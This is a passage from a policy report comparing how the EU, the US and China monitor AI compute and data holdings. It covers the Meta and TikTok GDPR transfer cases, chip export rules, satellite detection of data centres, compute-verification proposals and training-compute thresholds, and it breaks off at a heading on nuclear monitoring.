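The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts sending personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A transfer is lawful if the European Commission has decided that the destination country protects data adequately. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) lists 15 countries and territories with such a decision, including the United States but not China. Without such a decision, a company can use standard contract clauses, but it must show that the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's under the destination country's law and practice.

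The Irish regulator has applied this test to Meta, an American company, and TikTok, a Chinese-owned one, because both have their European headquarters in Dublin. Their cases are the closest thing to a controlled comparison under existing law.

In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice found that American surveillance law left Europeans with too little protection. Meta relied on contract clauses and extra safeguards to send Facebook users' data to the United States. The Data Protection Commission decided in May 2023 that these arrangements did not address the risks the court had identified, according to its *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US*.

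The Irish regulator had proposed only to suspend Meta's data transfers. Four of the 47 other data protection authorities involved also wanted a fine, and two of those four wanted Meta to deal with the data it had already sent. The Irish regulator thought going further than a suspension would be disproportionate. The European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, settled the dispute by requiring a fine, which the regulator set at €1.2 billion in its final decision.

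TikTok stored European users' data in Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could access it remotely. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) describes the case as the first enforcement of the EU's data transfer rules to involve China, and the first to involve remote access. TikTok argued that the relevant Chinese laws did not apply to data that staff only viewed from China. But it had also given the regulator its own assessment of why parts of Chinese law were not equivalent to EU law. The regulator took this into account, along with the National Intelligence Law and three other security laws, and found that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" adequate protection. It fined the company €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for not telling users that their data went to China.

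Throughout the inquiry, which lasted more than three years, TikTok also said that it stored no European data in China. The regulator learned that this was false only when TikTok reported in April 2025 that it had discovered some there in February. Even an authority with strong legal powers may therefore depend on what a holder chooses to admit.

| | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on foreign law | The EU court's findings on American surveillance | TikTok's own assessment of Chinese law |
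| Fine | €1.2 billion, against the Irish regulator's wishes | €530 million, with no objection from other authorities |
| Order | Suspend transfers within five months and end unlawful storage within six | Comply within six months or suspend transfers |
| Effect on transfers | They continued under a new EU-US agreement | They continued while courts considered the appeal, and the High Court then cancelled the order |

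Neither case required proof that an intelligence agency had read anyone's data. According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), Ireland's High Court went further when TikTok appealed, holding that a regulator does not have to examine the foreign country's laws itself because a gap in the company's own assessment is enough to establish a breach. Regulators can therefore apply the test to holders from secretive states, where a European official would struggle to find out how the security services behave.

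The fines are poor evidence of bias in either direction. Ireland opposed fining the American company, but the board overruled it. Two years later, Ireland fined Chinese-owned TikTok under the same article. That change may reflect the board's decision rather than harsher treatment of TikTok.

Politics made a bigger difference than the fines. In July 2023, about three months before Meta had to stop its transfers, the Commission decided that a new agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, gave Europeans' data adequate protection. The US government had limited its surveillance on paper and set up a special court for Europeans' complaints. The Commission's decision let Meta keep sending data lawfully. TikTok cannot do the same because the EU has no such agreement with China. The legal test is the same for every country, but a government that negotiates successfully can spare its companies from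 having to pass it individually.

Both companies appealed. Meta's challenge was stuck until February 2026, when the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) ruled in a case about Meta-owned WhatsApp that companies can challenge the board's binding decisions directly. Newman (2026) reported that Meta's case could now proceed.

In TikTok's case, the High Court put the suspension order on hold in November 2025, and RTÉ reported that the Supreme Court later confirmed that transfers could continue during the appeal. On June 3, 2026, the High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law. But it found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had failed to explain why Project Clover, TikTok's program for protecting European data, did not justify a milder remedy. The court cancelled the corrective orders and told the regulator to reconsider.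 The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* notes that TikTok could keep moving data to China in the meantime.

The June 3 judgment also confirmed that the regulator could fine TikTok but left the amount for later, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. The same judge ruled separately on the fines on June 30. Irish fines become payable only once a court confirms them. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that companies had paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion the regulator had imposed, so Meta and TikTok can each have paid at most a small fraction of their fines by September 2026.

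The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on which Meta relies, may not last. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier EU-US agreements because of American surveillance. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) reports that the present agreement survived its first court test in September 2025, and that the French politician Philippe Latombe then appealed. In 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, against the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices American companies' promises under the agreement. The Austrian privacy group noyb argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling had major implications for the transfers. EU and US officials disagreed with that view in November, according to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting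 Data Privacy Framework*. They negotiated or administer the agreement, so their confidence is not strong evidence. The surveillance continues, and Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, reports that Section 702 lets officials compel American providers to help until March 2027.

Americans can fairly complain about European double standards. The GDPR does not cover the national security work of EU governments, so Poland's intelligence agencies never had to pass the test that American agencies failed. Other European law constrains these agencies to some extent. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU law applies when a government orders phone companies to keep or hand over data, but it does not cover spying that an agency does with its own equipment, such as spyware.

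### American controls on Chinese users of compute

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. The requirement now covers every country under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, as well as Macau. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that the requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in these places. An exporter would therefore need a licence to ship chips to a ByteDance subsidiary in Dublin, but not to an Irish company in the same city.

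Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in foreign data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since November 19, restricts this. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know the data center receiving them will supply a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the listed countries. The requirement also applies if the data center takes on such customers later. Data centers that already had such customers must get a licence by February 17, 2027, or face export restrictions. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

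Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across all data centers that work together as one. A chip's figure is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A large cluster today has hundreds of times as many.

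These rules let American officials learn a great deal. Data centers and chip exporters must find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* explains that a separate January 2026 rule allows case-by-case licences for some chips sold to China itself, such as Nvidia's H200. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters under that rule must also give the Commerce Department lists of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

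The department can refuse licences and punish exporters who ignore the rules. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Since November, exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have needed a licence because buyers there might divert the chips. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The US government may therefore know more about the chips an American company has in Malaysia than about those it has in Texas.

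A rule like this can't show whether Chinese companies use compute more dangerously than others, because nobody else has to report comparable information. It also gives a Chinese company little incentive to behave well, although officials can distinguish civilian from military users when reviewing applications.

### Data sales and the sale of TikTok

American data rules also depend on the buyer's country. Under a Justice Department rule in force since April 2025, American companies may not sell bulk sensitive data to buyers tied to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The threshold for "bulk" is lower for more sensitive data: 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 devices for precise locations, 10,000 people for health or financial records and 100,000 people for ordinary identifiers. The rule covers certain data about government staff and sites in any amount.

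The rule's thresholds are a workable alternative to bytes and headcounts, which are bad measures of data, and they don't depend on a list of hostile countries. A neutral law could use the same numbers to decide which holders must register. The present rule produces much less information than a register would. Companies must keep records, audit certain permitted dealings and report any forbidden purchase offers they turn down, but they don't have to declare their databases. The rule also exempts the US government's official business, so a broker that may not sell location records to a company in Shenzhen can still sell them to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

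Congress treated TikTok more harshly than the Irish regulator did. A law of April 2024 named TikTok and ByteDance, and required ByteDance to sell the app's American business or lose access to American app stores. It also let the president apply the same requirement to other large apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. It accepted the risk that the Chinese government could obtain data on 170 million American users as sufficient justification, without requiring evidence that it had done so.

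President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and the sale closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each took 15 percent of the new company, while ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the legal limit. The law was meant to keep Americans' data away from China, but the sale gave a fund belonging to another foreign state a large stake in the company that holds the data.

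In Ireland, TikTok could have kept transferring data by proving that the data was safe. In the United States, its offer to store American data with Oracle under outside supervision did not satisfy the government, because the law targeted the app's ownership. A ban based on ownership is simpler to enforce, since officials can read a share register more easily than they can check who has opened a database. But it gives the company no way to earn better treatment except by changing owners.

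### What American developers report at home

For a little over a year, the United States had a neutral reporting duty for compute. Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered two groups:

- Companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP had to report the training, how they protected the finished model and the results of safety tests.
- Anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s in one data center had to report its location and total computing power.

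Measured in 16-bit operations, the order's cluster threshold was about 100,000 H100s, roughly 130 times the amount that now brings a foreign data center with Chinese customers under the licensing rule. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked the order the day he took office, January 20, 2025, before the proposal became final.

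No general federal duty to declare clusters or training runs appears to have replaced the old reporting requirement. Officials now depend more on agreements with individual companies, such as the early access Anthropic promised after the June 2026 order. These agreements may let the government examine a model more closely than the old reports did. But they cover only the companies that sign them, and outsiders can't easily tell what each company has promised.

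California has filled part of the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, which covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, wherever they are based. The largest must publish their safety plans and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the EU's AI Act largely doesn't cover. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, that requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

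California does not require developers to declare their chips, and its frontier AI law does not cover companies that only rent out compute. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made operators of large clusters identify customers who rented enough compute to train a leading model.

### How China monitors its own computing centers

China's government counts its data centers mainly for economic reasons. Local governments and companies rushed to build many of them, and many stood partly idle. In 2025 the national planning agency surveyed the industry, while the industry ministry worked on a network to connect public computing centers and sell their spare capacity. The ministry wants common identifiers for computing resources by 2026 and a largely connected national system by 2028.

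If the system works as planned, Chinese officials will know where much of the country's compute is and how busy it is. American officials cannot require that much information about a cluster in Texas. Chinese officials can use the information to steer new construction and move work between regions, while foreigners see only totals and selected examples. Because the system is designed to sell spare capacity, its operators have no reason to include the army's computers or to record smuggled chips that their owners want to hide.

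China's rules for AI services are closer to Europe's. Since 2023, developers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering it to people in China. These requirements apply to both foreign and Chinese services, but not to models used only inside an organisation. Regulators are concerned about political content as well as safety, so registration also helps the government control what chatbots tell people.

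China also uses thresholds for data exports. A company needs official approval to send abroad the personal data of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive data on more than 10,000. Chinese law also forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without permission. A Chinese cloud company could therefore be breaking the law if it gave its customer records to a foreign monitor.

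### Holders with nothing to disclose

These laws leave some of the largest holders with very little to report, while some small ones face close scrutiny. Typical cases look like this:

| Holder | What it must disclose |
|---|---|
| American developer training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Safety information to California, and training compute to the EU if it offers the model there |
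| American cloud company with a million H100-equivalents in Texas | No chip count or list of users |
| Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Its ownership, to a data center that needs an American licence to serve it |
| Chinese company with 100,000 H100-equivalents in Inner Mongolia | Capacity to Chinese officials, but nothing to a foreign authority |
| Army or intelligence agency in any of these countries | Nothing to an outside authority under any of these laws |

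The cloud company's case would be easy to fix, since the US and the EU could each act without anyone else's agreement. The US could restore the 2023 duty to report large computing clusters and add a requirement to name the largest customers. The EU could require data centres to list their chips and tenants in their energy reports.

Governments could also learn more about data by questioning those who sell it. California requires data brokers to register with the state and, under a 2025 amendment, to disclose whether they sold or shared data in the past year with foreign actors, the federal government, police forces or generative AI developers. This is one of the few rules that treat a domestic agency, a foreign power and an AI company alike. The disclosures don't include how many people's records were sold or shared, and they don't cover data that agencies collect themselves.

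State holdings are much harder to reach. A legislature can order its own army to declare its computers, at least in secret, but has no practical way to make a foreign army do so. That would take an agreement between governments, and no treaty in force requires a state to declare its AI compute or databases to anyone.

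## Can outsiders tell how much compute and data someone holds?

Outsiders can estimate how much compute the largest companies own, and they can find many very large data centers without the owners' help. They know much less about small sites and about what the chips at any site are doing. The amount of data someone holds is even harder to estimate, because anyone can easily copy data and store it almost anywhere.

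Monitoring compute is possible because AI chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The finished chips need a building, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment.

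*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led paper by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that compute is easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. It distinguishes unilateral checks, which a state can make without the other side's consent, from cooperative ones, in which the other side helps to prove that it is complying. Satellites and other national technical means can reveal roughly how much computing infrastructure a rival is building, but they can't reliably show what the rival computes, which takes cooperation to check.

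Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks:

- Follow new chips from the factory to a data center.
- Find existing chips that nobody has declared.
- Check how known sites use their chips.

A comparison of eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements found that they focus mostly on checking known sites, but it predicts that the search for undeclared chips will fail first. If that search fails, monitors see only what holders choose to show them.

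### Following new chips

A chip registry would work much like a vehicle registry. The factory would record each chip's serial number, and each owner would report buying, moving, selling or scrapping it. The data center would confirm that the chip had arrived. Inspectors could then pick 200 serial numbers at random from a site's list and ask to see those chips. If 2 percent of the listed chips had gone elsewhere, the chance of finding all 200 in place would be less than 2 percent.

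A chip's response time could also help confirm its location, as Brass and Aarne describe in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers and can't be in mainland China. The test isn't precise enough to distinguish between neighboring buildings.

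Registries don't show who rents the chips, so cloud companies would have to check their customers too. They would record who each customer is, who owns it and how much compute it uses, as American rules now require for some Chinese customers. They would need to report this to a single office, because a customer can rent from several companies at once. The office could estimate a customer's compute from its bills alone. For example, 10,000 H100s rented for 30 days could perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if they ran at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed. But the bill would look the same whether the customer trained one large model or served millions of users.

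Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips reliably, because few factories make them and governments could halt production at any that refused to cooperate. That assumes every government with such a factory takes part. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. A registry run by Nvidia, TSMC and their governments would therefore miss a growing part of China's compute unless Beijing joined.

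### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Epoch AI has shown that a small research group can learn a lot about data centers from public sources. According to the *Methodology* for its data center database, its researchers start with news, company announcements and other databases, then search satellite images of the area. A modern AI data center usually has large cooling units outside, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

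The researchers also use a site's cooling equipment to estimate how many chips it holds. They count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From this they estimate the site's electrical power, which they divide by the power each chip needs. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document listed almost exactly the same capacity. The method failed at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where the researchers mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They expect about 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

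American data centers are easier to study than most because they normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and many local governments put the documents online. Epoch AI's database still consists mostly of American sites. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, does similar work for paying clients, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can also intercept communications, but outsiders can't judge how many data centers the agencies have found.

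Size matters most. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what an observer could see at three sizes:

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Appearance from outside | Data centers worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant that is unusually large for the building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
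| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, but that below this size they quickly become hard to tell from ordinary buildings. The evidence for this boundary is thin and comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centers in satellite images. In its test, the program recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

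Finding a data center in a large country is also harder than recognising one in a photograph. If a program searched images of 100,000 buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the ordinary ones, investigators would have about 1,000 false alarms to check, roughly as many as there are data centers of 10 MW or more in the world. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become difficult at 10 MW. Epoch AI also finds that some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, though they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

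The boundary will move as chips improve, because satellite images show cooling equipment rather than computing power. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, a 10 MW site would hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s instead of 10,000.

Electricity records can help if a utility or its government cooperates. Most businesses use less power at night, but a data center's use barely changes. Cold stores and some factories also have steady demand, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137. A utility could therefore give inspectors a list of places to visit, but the records alone wouldn't prove that any of them held AI chips.

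People who build or work at a site, even a small one, may know what it is for. A monitor could let them report it confidentially and offer them protection from dismissal or prosecution. But fewer people know about a small site, and an engineer in Inner Mongolia who contacted a foreign monitor would take a much greater risk than one in Texas.

All these estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site, and they are less reliable if the owner is. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end of that range would be hard to hide.

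### How much compute is unaccounted for?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how much compute could be missing. They write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a named company, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that these figures are in H100-equivalents, not individual chips. This means 78 percent of the computing power has a named owner. The remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents include 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million that belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

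Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving perhaps a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

The bound is weak because Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales and doesn't track individual chips. Its total for Microsoft could be right even if 50,000 of the chips were somewhere unexpected. The error Epoch AI corrected in April 2026 was also about as large as the bound. But much of the missing million is probably spread across different places. The chips smuggled into China, for example, passed through many dealers.

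Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its public database of data centers covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of compute at identified sites at 15 percent, but that figure appears to be out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave the same figure for 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, when the world total was about 15 million. Those sites would hold only 12 percent of a world total of 20.2 million, and Epoch AI has since added many more sites.

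A registry of new chips would make undeclared older chips matter less over time. If one million H100-equivalents stayed hidden while the world's stock doubled every nine months from 20 million, and every new chip was registered, the hidden share would fall from 5 percent to 0.6 percent in 27 months. The hidden chips could still be dangerous, though, because training methods keep improving and the same chips could train more capable models.

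### Checking what a known site is doing

A monitor that finds 100,000 chips in a building doesn't know what they are for. Epoch AI often can't even tell which company rents the chips it finds.

The simplest source is the compute user's own records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log every job with the number of chip-hours, the person who started it, and the model or data involved. The company would sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers or research into more capable models, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Companies can start without a law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute and a plan to have independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside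 the company.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would then have strong reasons to misreport. They think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, 6 percent of the compute it used is about 104,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in two weeks at 40 percent of peak speed. Such an audit could establish a company's main activities, but it might miss a secret project run by a few executives.

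Rival governments would trust each other's logs even less, so they would need to test whether the declared work really took place. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training for an inspector to examine later. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that governments could add to existing data centers fairly quickly. A check based on network taps and repeated calculations would go roughly like this:

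1. The operator declares each job and keeps the program, the data and the results.
2. Devices on the network cables, called taps, record the traffic between computers.
3. The inspector chooses pieces of the declared work at random.
4. Computers supplied by both sides repeat those pieces, so that neither has to trust the other's machines.
5. The two sides compare the new results with the recorded ones.

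Inspectors who choose declared pieces of work at random need to repeat only a small share of them. If 1 percent of the pieces were false, an inspector who repeated 300 would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). The number needed is the same whether the company declared a million pieces or a billion. The inspector has to allow for small differences between the original and repeated results, because different types of chips can round numbers differently.

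Rerunning declared jobs can't reveal a job the operator never declared, so inspectors would also have to count the chips, look for cables without taps and compare electricity use with the declared jobs. Cameras could show whether anyone moved equipment between visits, and a right to inspect at short notice would give the operator less time to prepare. This access could expose trade and military secrets, so the monitored state may reject a system even if it works technically.

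Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could spread training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. They see much worse prospects for verifying rules about weapons. An armed drone carries its own chips, moves around and holds military secrets, so few armies would let a rival inspect it closely.

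*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) recommends six layers of checks, so that one failure doesn't ruin the whole system. The layers combine security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. If each layer missed half of all violations and the failures were independent, only one violation in 64 would get past all six. Real failures are unlikely to be fully independent, since a government that bribes inspectors may also intimidate whistleblowers. Many of the devices still need to be built and tested.

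A simple declaration of holdings needs much less than this. Inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters today if the owner lets them in.

### Thresholds in current proposals

Monitors can't check every computer, so they need a compute threshold. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one, all published in 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Their main purpose is to limit AI development, but most would also monitor or license work below the level they would ban.

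| Proposal | Monitor or license training above | Ban training above | Monitor or license clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No threshold |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s (about 50 H100s) |
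| Aguirre | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s (about 500 H100s) |

The highest training threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 21 minutes, 10<sup>25</sup> in 15 days, 10<sup>26</sup> in five months and 10<sup>27</sup> in four years. Even 16 H100s could reach 10<sup>22</sup> in about nine days, so a threshold that low would cover many university projects.

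Monitors couldn't use satellites to enforce any of the three cluster thresholds, which are all far below 10,000 H100s. They would have to rely on chip registries, sales records and honest declarations. They would also have many more owners to track. With 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, at most 2,000 owners could meet a threshold of 10,000, while up to 1.25 million could meet a threshold of 16.

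### Why a fixed threshold ages

A fixed threshold for training compute becomes outdated in two ways. Developers use more compute each year, so more models exceed it, including some that are no longer remarkable. Training methods also improve, so developers can build equally capable models while staying below it.

Anthropic's recent disclosure is strong evidence of the second problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable models anywhere, were trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in California's law. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute the models took.

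Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticised a proposed safety threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP because it could burden smaller developers. He said leading models used about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a tenth of that, raising the threshold to 10<sup>27</sup> would exempt many of the models it was meant to cover.

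The disclosure also makes small sites more important. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in five months. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Someone replied that Kaplan had written "most", so the largest Claude models could still exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

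The worry is reasonable, but a final training run is only part of what it takes to build a leading model. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 30 hours. The company needs the rest of its compute for experiments, other models and serving customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Someone with 10,000 hidden chips would therefore struggle to match Anthropic without stealing or copying its methods.

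Some kinds of training also add more ability per FLOP than others. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then often train it further to reason through problems. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* concludes that, for recent leading models, extra compute probably adds more ability in the reasoning stage than in the first. Two models trained with the same total compute could therefore differ greatly in ability.

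Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But models with similar loss can differ in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of finished models with other measures, such as AI's share of the work of building new models.

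Compute thresholds remain useful for deciding who must report, because a monitor can estimate compute before a model exists, but they are a poor way to decide which models are dangerous. A monitor could review the threshold every year and also require a report from any developer whose model scored above a set level on capability tests, however little compute it used.

### Why data is harder to monitor

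The methods that work for chips mostly fail for data. A database has no factory serial number, and it can be stored in an ordinary building with almost no power. Inspectors also can't rule out hidden copies.

Chips of the same model are interchangeable, while the value of data depends on its content and on what else the holder has. Two harmless databases can become sensitive when someone combines them, for example by matching anonymous phone locations with a list of addresses. An inspector might have to read the data to judge a holding properly, which would expose people's records to another outsider.

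A finished model reveals only a little about its developer's data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports recovering more than 10,000 memorised training passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. This proves that the model was trained on those passages, but doesn't show what else OpenAI held. Tests of whether a given text was in a model's training data are much less reliable. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that they were mostly little better than guessing.

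### What audits, legal demands and leaks have revealed

Outsiders learn most of what they know about large data holdings from insiders or from people with legal power. In 2015 Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data through a personality quiz. Facebook asked Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, and the consultancy certified that it had. In March 2018 newspapers reported, based partly on what former employee Christopher Wylie told them, that copies still existed. Facebook later estimated that the case involved up to 87 million people.

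The British data regulator took several days to get a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica's offices. Moving thousands of AI chips out of a building in that time would be difficult and conspicuous, but a company could delete or copy a database overnight. The Irish regulator had similar trouble with TikTok, which wrongly told it for years that no European data was stored in China.

Individuals can sometimes learn what a company holds on them. In 2011 Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, used his right under European law to ask Facebook for his records. He received 1,222 pages, including messages he thought he had deleted. Such a request works if the company answers honestly, but it reveals little about other people's records, and intelligence agencies can usually refuse it.

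Lawsuits can reveal more because courts can order a company to produce internal documents. Authors who sued Anthropic for copyright infringement learned how it had built its library of books. In June 2025 the judge found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Measuring the company's computers from outside would not have revealed these downloads. But the authors had to sue to get this information, and it was mainly about books.

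Leaks are often the only source of information about what states hold. They revealed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and much of what outsiders know about the Xinjiang police platform. In 2022 someone offered to sell records on a billion Chinese people, supposedly from the Shanghai police. Journalists telephoned people named in a sample, and several confirmed their details, but nobody outside has confirmed the size of the full database. Monitors can't count on leaks, which come at random and often years too late.

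Monitors could learn more by watching how holders collect and use data than by trying to count it. Cameras and checkpoints are visible, and governments often buy them through contracts, such as the Chinese police contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied. Data brokers can disclose who their customers are, as California now partly requires. Inside a known database, a log can record who searched for whom, but some software bypasses the log, as the FBI's filtering tool did, so an auditor would need to test the software as well as read the log. Even then, the auditor would not learn about copies kept elsewhere.

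## What do nuclear, chemical and financial monitoring show?

International bodies already monitor nuclear material, chemical plants, nuclear explosions and large banks. Inspectors of nuclear material openly treat five countries differently from the rest, while the other three systems, on paper, apply the same rules to every member. In all four, powerful states have refused or softened their obligations. Each system also relies on something AI lacks, such as a substance a laboratory can identify, so governments couldn't simply copy any of them.

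### Nuclear material

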